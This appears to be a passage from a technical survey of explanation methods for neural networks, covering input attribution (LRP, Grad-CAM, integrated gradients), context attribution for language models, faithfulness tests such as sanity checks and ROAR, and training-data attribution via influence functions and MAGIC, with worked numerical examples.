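Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the output by working backwards through the network. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the output. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to it:

Ri = sum over j of [xi wij / (sum over k of xk wkj)] × Rj

Here xi is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, wij is the weight from unit i to unit j above it, and k runs over all units that feed unit j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output. A unit with an activation of 0 receives no relevance, so 0 represents absence throughout the network. Other versions of the rule add a small number to the denominator, since dividing by a total near 0 gives huge scores.

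Because LRP uses the internal layers, it can score the same inputs differently for two networks that always give the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair of networks that compute max(0, x1 − x2 − 1) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − x2), which are equal when the inputs aren't negative. Both output 1 for the input (3,1), but under the rule above, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the standard LRP rules as giving the same scores for equivalent networks, but this example shows that the basic rule doesn't.

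Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which are image networks that look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Each pattern has a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last set of these maps and calculates:

weight of map k = average over positions of ∂(class score)/∂(activation of map k)

heat at a position = max(0, sum over k of weight of map k × activation of map k there)

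It then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. Here, too, an activation of 0 stands for absence. The heat map is coarse because the last feature maps are. If higher activations on the left of a feature map raise the class score and those on the right lower it equally, the effects average to 0, so the map gets a weight of 0 and disappears from the explanation. A later version, HiResCAM, omits the averaging.

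### Two networks with the same scores

Networks A ("both on") and B ("at least one on") both output 1 for the input (1,1). The table gives the scores of x1 and x2. It leaves out Grad-CAM, which needs feature maps.

| Method | Stand-in for absence | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient | None | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline (0,0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
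| Shapley values | Baseline (0,0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally, no penalty | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LRP, basic rule | Activation of 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | Baseline (1,0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Near (1,1), network A computes x1 + x2 − 1, so its gradient is 1 for each input. Network B computes (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1), which is always 1, so its gradient is 0. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), network A's gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, while network B's is 1 and then 0, so both gradients average 0.5. Shapley values are computed by adding the inputs one at a time. The second input added gets all the credit in network A, and the first gets it in network B. Each input is added first in half the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 in both networks.

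The scores (0.5, 0.5) correctly show that the two inputs mattered equally, but they fit two different rules. Occlusion and the gradient distinguish the networks, but they give network B the same scores, (0, 0), as a network that outputs 1 for every input.

The baseline (1,0) differs from the input only in that x2 is off. Turning x2 on raises network A's output by 1 and leaves network B's unchanged. Comparing several baselines can therefore reveal a difference between the networks that a single baseline does not show. Similarly, as LIME gives less weight to the copy with both inputs off, its scores move from (0.5, 0.5) towards (1, 1) for network A and (0, 0) for network B. The LRP rule above leaves the bias out of the division. If the bias received a share of the relevance, the LRP scores would also be (1, 1) for network A and (0, 0) for network B.

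### Documents and sentences in a prompt

Language models often answer from documents in the prompt, such as search results. Context attribution scores these documents, or their sentences, by how much they affected the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ordinary citation, which finds passages that support the answer. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the prompt may support its answer, but context attribution should still find that sentence.

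ContextCite removes a random half or so of the sentences and records the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. After doing this repeatedly, it fits a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w1v1 + … + wdvd

Here vi is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and wi is the sentence's score. The logarithm turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size, which suits a linear model better. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly 0. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough to score a context of 98 sentences.

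Even 32 extra runs for every answer are expensive. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the cost of removing passages one at a time by using smaller models as substitutes and discarding unpromising passages early. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, went further with a method called AT2, which needs no removals for a new answer. It uses the model's attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention mechanism, each of which gives every earlier token a weight:

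score of a sentence = sum over heads of θh × attention from head h to the sentence

Some attention heads are more useful than others. When a small model answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head gave high weights to the distances "27", "21" and "25", while others concentrated on unrelated words. A plain average over all heads was therefore inaccurate for some models. AT2 learns the coefficients θh from 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 was about as accurate as a ContextCite-style fit with many removals, but it needs access to the model's attention weights.

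AT2 can also score the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the prompt's influence through all the text the model has already written, which, according to the paper, other context attribution methods ignore. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends context attribution to conversations in which a model acts over many turns.

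Retrieved documents often repeat one another, and then the model behaves like network B. If two passages contain the same fact, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score close to 0. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a structural failure of methods that score passages by their separate effects. ContextCite is less prone to this failure because some of its random removals delete both passages. Shapley values can also divide the credit between the passages, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) finds them feasible only for small numbers of documents.

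The second copy of a fact may also be in the model's weights. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) further trained three language models on cybersecurity texts. They then asked questions with a context that was half passages from those texts and half passages the models had not seen. They tested four attribution methods (ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley), but not AT2. Each method ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training, with agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. When they used the methods' scores to guess which passages a model had already learned, the best result was 52%, compared with 50% by chance.

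If the model would give the same answer without a passage, a score near 0 correctly shows that the answer didn't depend on that passage. It doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant or fails to support the answer. Trinh and colleagues nevertheless call the scores unfaithful, because they hold that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the fact.

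Newer methods haven't clearly overtaken ContextCite in accuracy. In the same study, it had the highest linear datamodeling score for all three models on every dataset tested. This score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of randomly removing parts of the context. ContextCite has an advantage on this measure because it fits almost the same quantity. When Trinh and colleagues instead measured whether the top passages were necessary and sufficient for correct answers, TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential passages, did best in seven of nine comparisons. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to name the information they relied on, using interventions to determine the correct labels.

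### Combinations, rules and origins

Input attribution is good at exposing a model's reliance on irrelevant features. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised boats by the water, trains by the rails and horses by a copyright watermark. A heat map of a single picture can sometimes reveal this, while testing on pictures with the same backgrounds could not. Integrated gradients showed that a network for classifying questions treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the network's design. ContextCite can find a passage that an attacker planted in the context to control the answer.

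Scoring each part of the input separately can't show that the output depends on a combination of parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. But when "never" is hidden, the classification of the sentence becomes negative, so "fails" is positive only in combination with "never".

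SPEX includes combinations by writing the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of parts that matters. Let s1 be −1 when x1 is on and +1 when it is off, and likewise for s2. The two small networks then become:

Network A = 1/4 − s1/4 − s2/4 + s1s2/4

Network B = 3/4 − s1/4 − s2/4 − s1s2/4

The terms for the single inputs are the same in both networks, but the term for the pair has opposite signs. The two inputs contribute more to the output together than separately in network A, and less in network B.

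With n parts there are 2^n possible terms, and earlier methods could handle only about 20 parts. SPEX relies on most terms being close to 0. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which parts to hide, so it can identify the large terms without testing every term. Kang and colleagues applied it to inputs with about 1,000 parts, where it predicted the effects of hiding random parts up to 20% better than methods that give each part a single score. At their settings, an input of that size takes tens of thousands of runs. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs fewer.

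Even a complete list of combinations gives only the output for each input, and networks with different internal steps can have the same list. Sundararajan and colleagues require networks with the same list to receive the same scores. This is reasonable for a method that assigns credit to inputs, but scores that meet the requirement, such as integrated gradients, can't be used to determine how the network computes its answer. They acknowledge that their method doesn't address "the logic employed by the network".

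The scores also do not show which training photographs led the classifier to associate water with boats. To correct this association, a developer would need to know whether a few photographs caused it or whether nearly all the boats in the training set were on water.

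## Do scores for parts of the input pass tests of faithfulness?

Researchers at first chose between heat maps largely by how convincing they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of heat map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. Some of the heat maps looked very similar to that output, even though an edge detector uses no trained network. A heat map's appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether it reflects the network.

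### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers, and drew a new heat map at each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If a method gives the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain how pictures relate to their labels.

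Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU unit during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers had random weights. Its maps changed in the label test but still highlighted parts of the picture that a person would find plausible.

Integrated gradients had mixed results. In one test picture, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were given random weights, and the sizes of the scores still correlated with the original sizes. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because the method multiplies an average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline,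 the scores are 0 everywhere except on the digit, even if noise replaces the gradient.

Later work found that the result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the right area to highlight was known in advance. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so Guided Backprop passed on these tasks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

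Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the weight test should not be used to rank methods. A method that returned random noise would do very well, because two noise maps have nothing in common, and gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise. The test also randomizes the top layers first, so the lower layers stay trained until the last steps. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should then give the lake a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomized, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of pictures with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. In this removal test, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient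 and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test.

*FedXCrop* (November 2026), a study of a crop disease classifier, illustrates the difficulty. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, averaged over 40 pictures.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
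| Classifier and several more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map whatever the classifier learned. But SmoothGrad does depend on trained weights, since the correlation fell to 0.26 when the whole network was random and would have stayed high if the image alone determined the map. Most of the fall came when the blocks just below the last one became random. Binder and colleagues' argument may explain why the correlation stayed high until then, because the layers still trained limit which parts of the picture can matter.

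The choice of similarity measure can also change whether a method passes the test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer for medical images that produces its own heat maps. After full randomisation, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, which suggests failure, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the scores (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) rank two patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

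Researchers still run the weight test, but they rely on it less. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits a widely used measure of image similarity because of Binder and colleagues' findings, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only to complement others. The test is still good for detecting methods that give the same map for any weights, but poor for judging which of two methods is more faithful when both respond to the weights.

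### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR, the removal test with retraining, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. To show why retraining matters, they deleted a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance, not from lost information.

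They then tested 18 versions of the scoring methods on three collections of photographs, deleting between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each combination. The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than chance, meaning that deleting the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels. SmoothGrad did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, did far better than chance on all three collections. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

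Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain the success of these two methods, but noticed that the two tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, latest version 2026), Song, Cha and Seo tested whether the shape of the deleted area matters by itself. They deleted half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs. New networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The rectangle therefore gets a much better ROAR score, even though neither deletion uses any information about a network. This is probably because pixels next to a small gap reveal much of what was in it.

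Song and colleagues then blurred existing heat maps before running ROAR. Blurring replaces each score with an average of the scores around it, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a later version of ROAR designed to remove some of its distortions, had the same weakness, as blurring improved its result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

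They also give an example in which a useless explanation scores better on ROAR than a perfect one. Suppose the correct label is always x1, while x2 is unrelated noise. Half the models rely on x1 and the other half on x2. A perfect explanation marks the input each model relies on, so for half the models ROAR deletes x2 and the label can still be read from x1. If an explanation marks x1 for every model, ROAR always deletes the only input that predicts the label. This explanation gets the better score, although it contains no information about the model.

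ROAR therefore measures how much useful information about the label the deleted pixels held, which depends only partly on what the original network used. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may do better partly because of the shape of the areas they select. Comparing them with random patches of similar shape and size would better show how much of their advantage reflects the network.

### Disagreement between methods and between measures

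Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards the refusal of a loan in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues measured how much six methods disagree: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared each method's top 11 words. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both score patches of neighbouring pixels, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which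 score single pixels.

On data about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This follows from how the methods are defined. For the model 3x1 + x2 at the input (1, 10), the gradient gives the scores (3, 1), while integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give (3, 10). The rankings are opposite, but both are exactly right. A small increase in x1 changes the output more than the same increase in x2, but x2 accounts for more of the difference in output from the baseline. Disagreement between methods is therefore not proof that any of them is unfaithful. The practical danger is that users don't know what each method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the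 conflict, 86% of the responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or were some form of "don't know".

Some disagreement remains even with a single method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where a complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. Suppose that two inputs carry nearly the same information, and that training twice gives two equally accurate models, one relying on the first input and one on the second. A faithful ranking would put a different input first for each model, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked. The proof is four lines long and has been verified in the proof checker Lean. The conflict matters to someone who wants to learn about the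 data, but someone auditing one particular model can accept a ranking that changes when the model does.

A reliable measure of faithfulness could still show which method is best for a given purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested several measures on four scoring methods and an edge detector, using one network for small colour pictures. When they replaced the highest-scored pixels first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best if the replacement was the average colour, but SHAP did best if the replacements were random colours. When they replaced the lowest-scored pixels first, which should do little harm if the scores are good, the edge detector was among the best. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, which can change to the average colour without much loss.

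The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured the rankings' consistency with a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. They stress that their results come from one network and only illustrate what can go wrong. Shanklin and colleagues later proved that common measures can reverse one another's rankings, so better measurement alone is unlikely to remove the conflict.

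### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights once seemed to explain a text classifier's answers without extra computation. In the networks discussed here, a recurrent layer reads the text and produces one vector for each word. The attention mechanism gives each vector a weight, and the network classifies the text from the weighted average. Many papers presented words with high weights as the reasons for the answer.

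In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. Keeping the rest of the network fixed, they also often found very different weights for the same text that left the output almost unchanged. They argued that if the network would have given the same answer while attending to other words, the original weights can't be the reason for that answer.

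Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, whereas a real network has to compute its weights from the text with a single set of parameters. They therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original's outputs while using attention as different as possible, with some success. But when they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context, the original weights helped it more than the imitators' did. The original weights apparently reflected something real about which words matter. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked almost as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little there in any case.

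Jain and Wallace expected an explanation to be the only one that fits the output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that several could be valid. The weak correlation between attention weights and gradients is also weaker evidence against attention than it seemed in 2019, because gradients themselves do badly in some tests. Another reason for caution is that each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours, so a high weight on a position needn't mean that the word there was important. Sun still includes attention among the ways to score words. AT2, a method for scoring sentences in a prompt, learns which attention heads are informative by removing parts of the prompt, rather than taking the weights at face value.

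### A limit on what the scores can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask whether a user can tell from the scores how the output would respond to a change in a feature. A rejected applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

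A model with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Completeness requires that feature's score to equal f(x) − f(baseline), regardless of how f behaves between the baseline and x. The table shows four models at x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| Output up to x = 0.8 | Output above x = 0.8 | Score from SHAP or integrated gradients | Gradient | Effect of raising x to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
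| 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 1.25x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25x | x − 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.1 |

The first three models have the same score, but raising x increases the output of one, lowers that of another and has no effect on the third. The last model has a score of 0 but is as sensitive to x as the first. For models with more features, Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to reduce the problem to a single feature. They keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed, whatever it is, and adjust the model further away until the feature's score reaches any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have identical scores.

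The theorem states the consequence for any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls". Let its sensitivity be its lowest chance of answering "rises" over all models whose output rises, and its specificity its lowest chance of answering "falls" over all models whose output falls. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. So no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

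The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range of interest, as a black image usually is. The set of possible models must also include functions made of straight pieces, like those in the table. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them the scores do show how the output responds. The theorem also doesn't cover networks A and B, because their inputs are only on or off.

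The guarantee covers every model in the set, so networks produced by ordinary training may still be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could predict the direction of the effect, or whether the effect would be large. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests used single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about large regions, which people usually look for in a heat map.

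In these cases, the scores correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but the error is using them to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The last model in the table shows why this doesn't follow.

### Starting from a defined task

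Bilodeau and colleagues propose specifying the question and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, a tester can change its pixels at random many times and see whether the output changes. If the output's rate of change is limited, any large response must extend over a range of inputs, so enough random trials will find it. For a watermark of 10 pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would have an over 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this guarantee is practical only for questions about a few features, and the method can't replace heat maps in general. For a sufficiently small change in one feature, the plain gradient is enough.

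The same reasoning applies to language models. Based on Trinh and colleagues' results, ContextCite is a reasonable choice for predicting the effect of deleting documents from a prompt, while TracLLM is a better starting point for finding the few passages that support a correct answer.

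## Which training examples shaped the output?

Training-data attribution scores each training example by how much the output would differ if the developers had trained the model without it. For the boat classifier, they could delete the photographs of boats on water, retrain it and check whether it still recognised boats. Repeating this separately for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so most methods estimate the effect from the original run.

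### The influence function

The usual starting point is the influence function, which Hampel developed in statistics in the 1970s and Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a full derivation. Let θ stand for all the model's weights and L(θ, z) for the loss on example z. Training on n examples looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Now add an extra term for one example, multiplied by a small number ε:

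θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [sum over i of L(θ, zi)] + ε × L(θ, z)

When ε is 0, this is ordinary training. When ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels the share of z in the average, which has the same effect as deleting z. The influence function measures how fast θ(ε) moves at ε = 0 and extrapolates to −1/n. At a minimum, the gradient is 0:

(1/n) × [sum over i of ∇L(θ(ε), zi)] + ε × ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0

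Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(θ, z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

H is the Hessian of the average loss, a matrix that records how fast the gradient for each weight changes as every other weight changes. Multiplying dθ/dε by −1/n gives the estimated shift in the weights after deleting z. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of an output f gives the estimated effect on the output:

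change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

In most studies, f is the loss on a test example, called the query. A positive score means that deleting z would make the model worse on the query, so z supported the model's behaviour.

A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, that outputs θ for every input. Its training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number z is (θ − z)²/2. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 4. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated shift in θ from deleting 10 is −6/4 = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is too small because it divides by the original four examples rather than the remaining three. With a million examples, this error would be negligible.

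Now take the number 5 as the query. The model's loss on it is (4 − 5)²/2 = 0.5. The formula predicts that deleting 10 would raise this loss by 1.5, but it actually rises by 4, to 4.5. The extra error arises because the formula approximates the query's loss curve with a straight line.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the gradient is 0, and that the Hessian is positive-definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers seldom train them to a minimum, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. If it is flat in any direction, the Hessian has no inverse.

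The standard remedy is to replace H with G + λI (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). Here G is an approximation of H with no negative curvature, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes the result invertible. This changes what the score means, so *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets its scores as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do.

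### From gradient similarity to MAGIC

The Hessian of a model with 100 million weights has 10 quadrillion entries and is too large to invert directly. Practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid inverting it.

Gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. The idea comes from TracIn. A training step on example z moves the weights by −(learning rate) × ∇L(z), which lowers the query's loss by about the learning rate times this dot product. TracIn adds up these products over the training run, while versions that need less compute use only the final weights.

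TrackStar first compresses the gradients by multiplying them by random matrices, which roughly preserves their dot products. It then estimates the Hessian from the compressed gradients, so directions shared by many examples count for less. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length.

K-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that layer's Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates it with two matrices of a million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC keeps the main directions of this approximation but remeasures how strongly the loss curves along each.

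TRAK approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights. It compresses gradients with random projections and averages its results over several saved versions of the model.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) requires neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian. It multiplies each training example's loss by an importance, normally 1, then works backwards through the entire training run, from the final weights to the first step. At each step, it calculates how the importance of the examples used there affected the query through that step, and how the query depended on the weights before it. Adding up an example's effects over all steps gives the exact rate at which the query would change with that example's importance. To estimate the effect of removing an example, MAGIC still extrapolates in a straight line from a slight reduction in its importance, so in the example of the mean,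 it would also estimate a shift of −1.5.

For a training example's influence score to be useful, small changes in the importance given to that example during training must have smooth effects on the trained model. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by treating the model's weights after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, but the scores then don't cover data used before that point.

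Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the output instead of the training examples. They make two copies of a language model and train one to produce the output more readily and the other to produce it less readily. The training examples whose losses differ most between the copies get the highest scores. This method, DABGO, relies on the hypothesis that influence is roughly the same from example to output as from output to example.

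### Causing an output and resembling it

Text search can link outputs to training data with much less computation. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. OLMoTrace searches a language model's training text for passages that match its output word for word. Such tools can show that a sentence was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it.

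A training example that resembles the query can even make the model's answer worse, while a dissimilar one improves it. In the example of the mean, 3 is the training number closest to the query 5, yet deleting it moves the mean from 4 to 4.33 and improves the answer. The furthest number, 10, is the only one whose deletion makes the answer worse. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) notes that training language models on contrasting or otherwise dissimilar examples can also lower the loss.

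*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples on seven language models. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, the activations of separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well, but agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task. Searching for similar text is therefore a poor substitute for estimating influence, regardless of which is more accurate.

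BM25 nevertheless does well in some tests of influence. Berdoz and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the examples that each method ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of the model's output changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the top example from BM25 changed it by 159%, compared with 134% for DABGO, 3.9% for TrackStar and 1.6% for a random example. But this test measures what an example would teach the finished model, so a near-copy of the output would have a large effect even if it had made no difference during training. They also retrained a model of literary texts without the top examples. Removing DABGO's choices did the most damage, but they checked only four outputs.

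### The linear datamodeling score

Retraining can test a method's predictions more systematically. The linear datamodeling score is calculated in four steps:

1. Delete a random share of the training examples, such as 1%, and repeat this to get many different subsets.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the estimated effects of the deleted examples.
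4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many queries.

A score of 1 means that the method ranked the retrained models correctly, and 0 means that its predictions were useless. Only the order counts, so consistently underestimating by 25% does not lower the score.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 1% of the data removed, it scored 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. They also tested it on a fine-tuned (further trained on new data) version of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. MAGIC scored 0.97 there, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. All the retrained models started from the same weights and saw the remaining data in the same order. This favours MAGIC, which analyses one particular run, over methods designed to predict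 how retrained models behave on average. The scores fell somewhat as they removed more data, because the straight-line estimate is less accurate for larger changes.

MAGIC's main disadvantage is that each query requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For a single query on CIFAR-10, this took about 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But those two methods do most of their work once and can reuse it for other queries, while MAGIC's total computing time grows with every query.

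In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (September 2026) tried to reduce this computation. A backward pass can start from a mixture of queries, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, and it returns the same mixture of their scores. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a few passes on carefully chosen mixtures and combined the results to approximate each query's scores. The table shows the linear datamodeling scores for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. SPELL is the version of their method designed for this measure.

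| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

SPELL gets about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the passes. It is better than the other low-compute options that Chen and colleagues tried, but it loses most of the accuracy that made MAGIC attractive.

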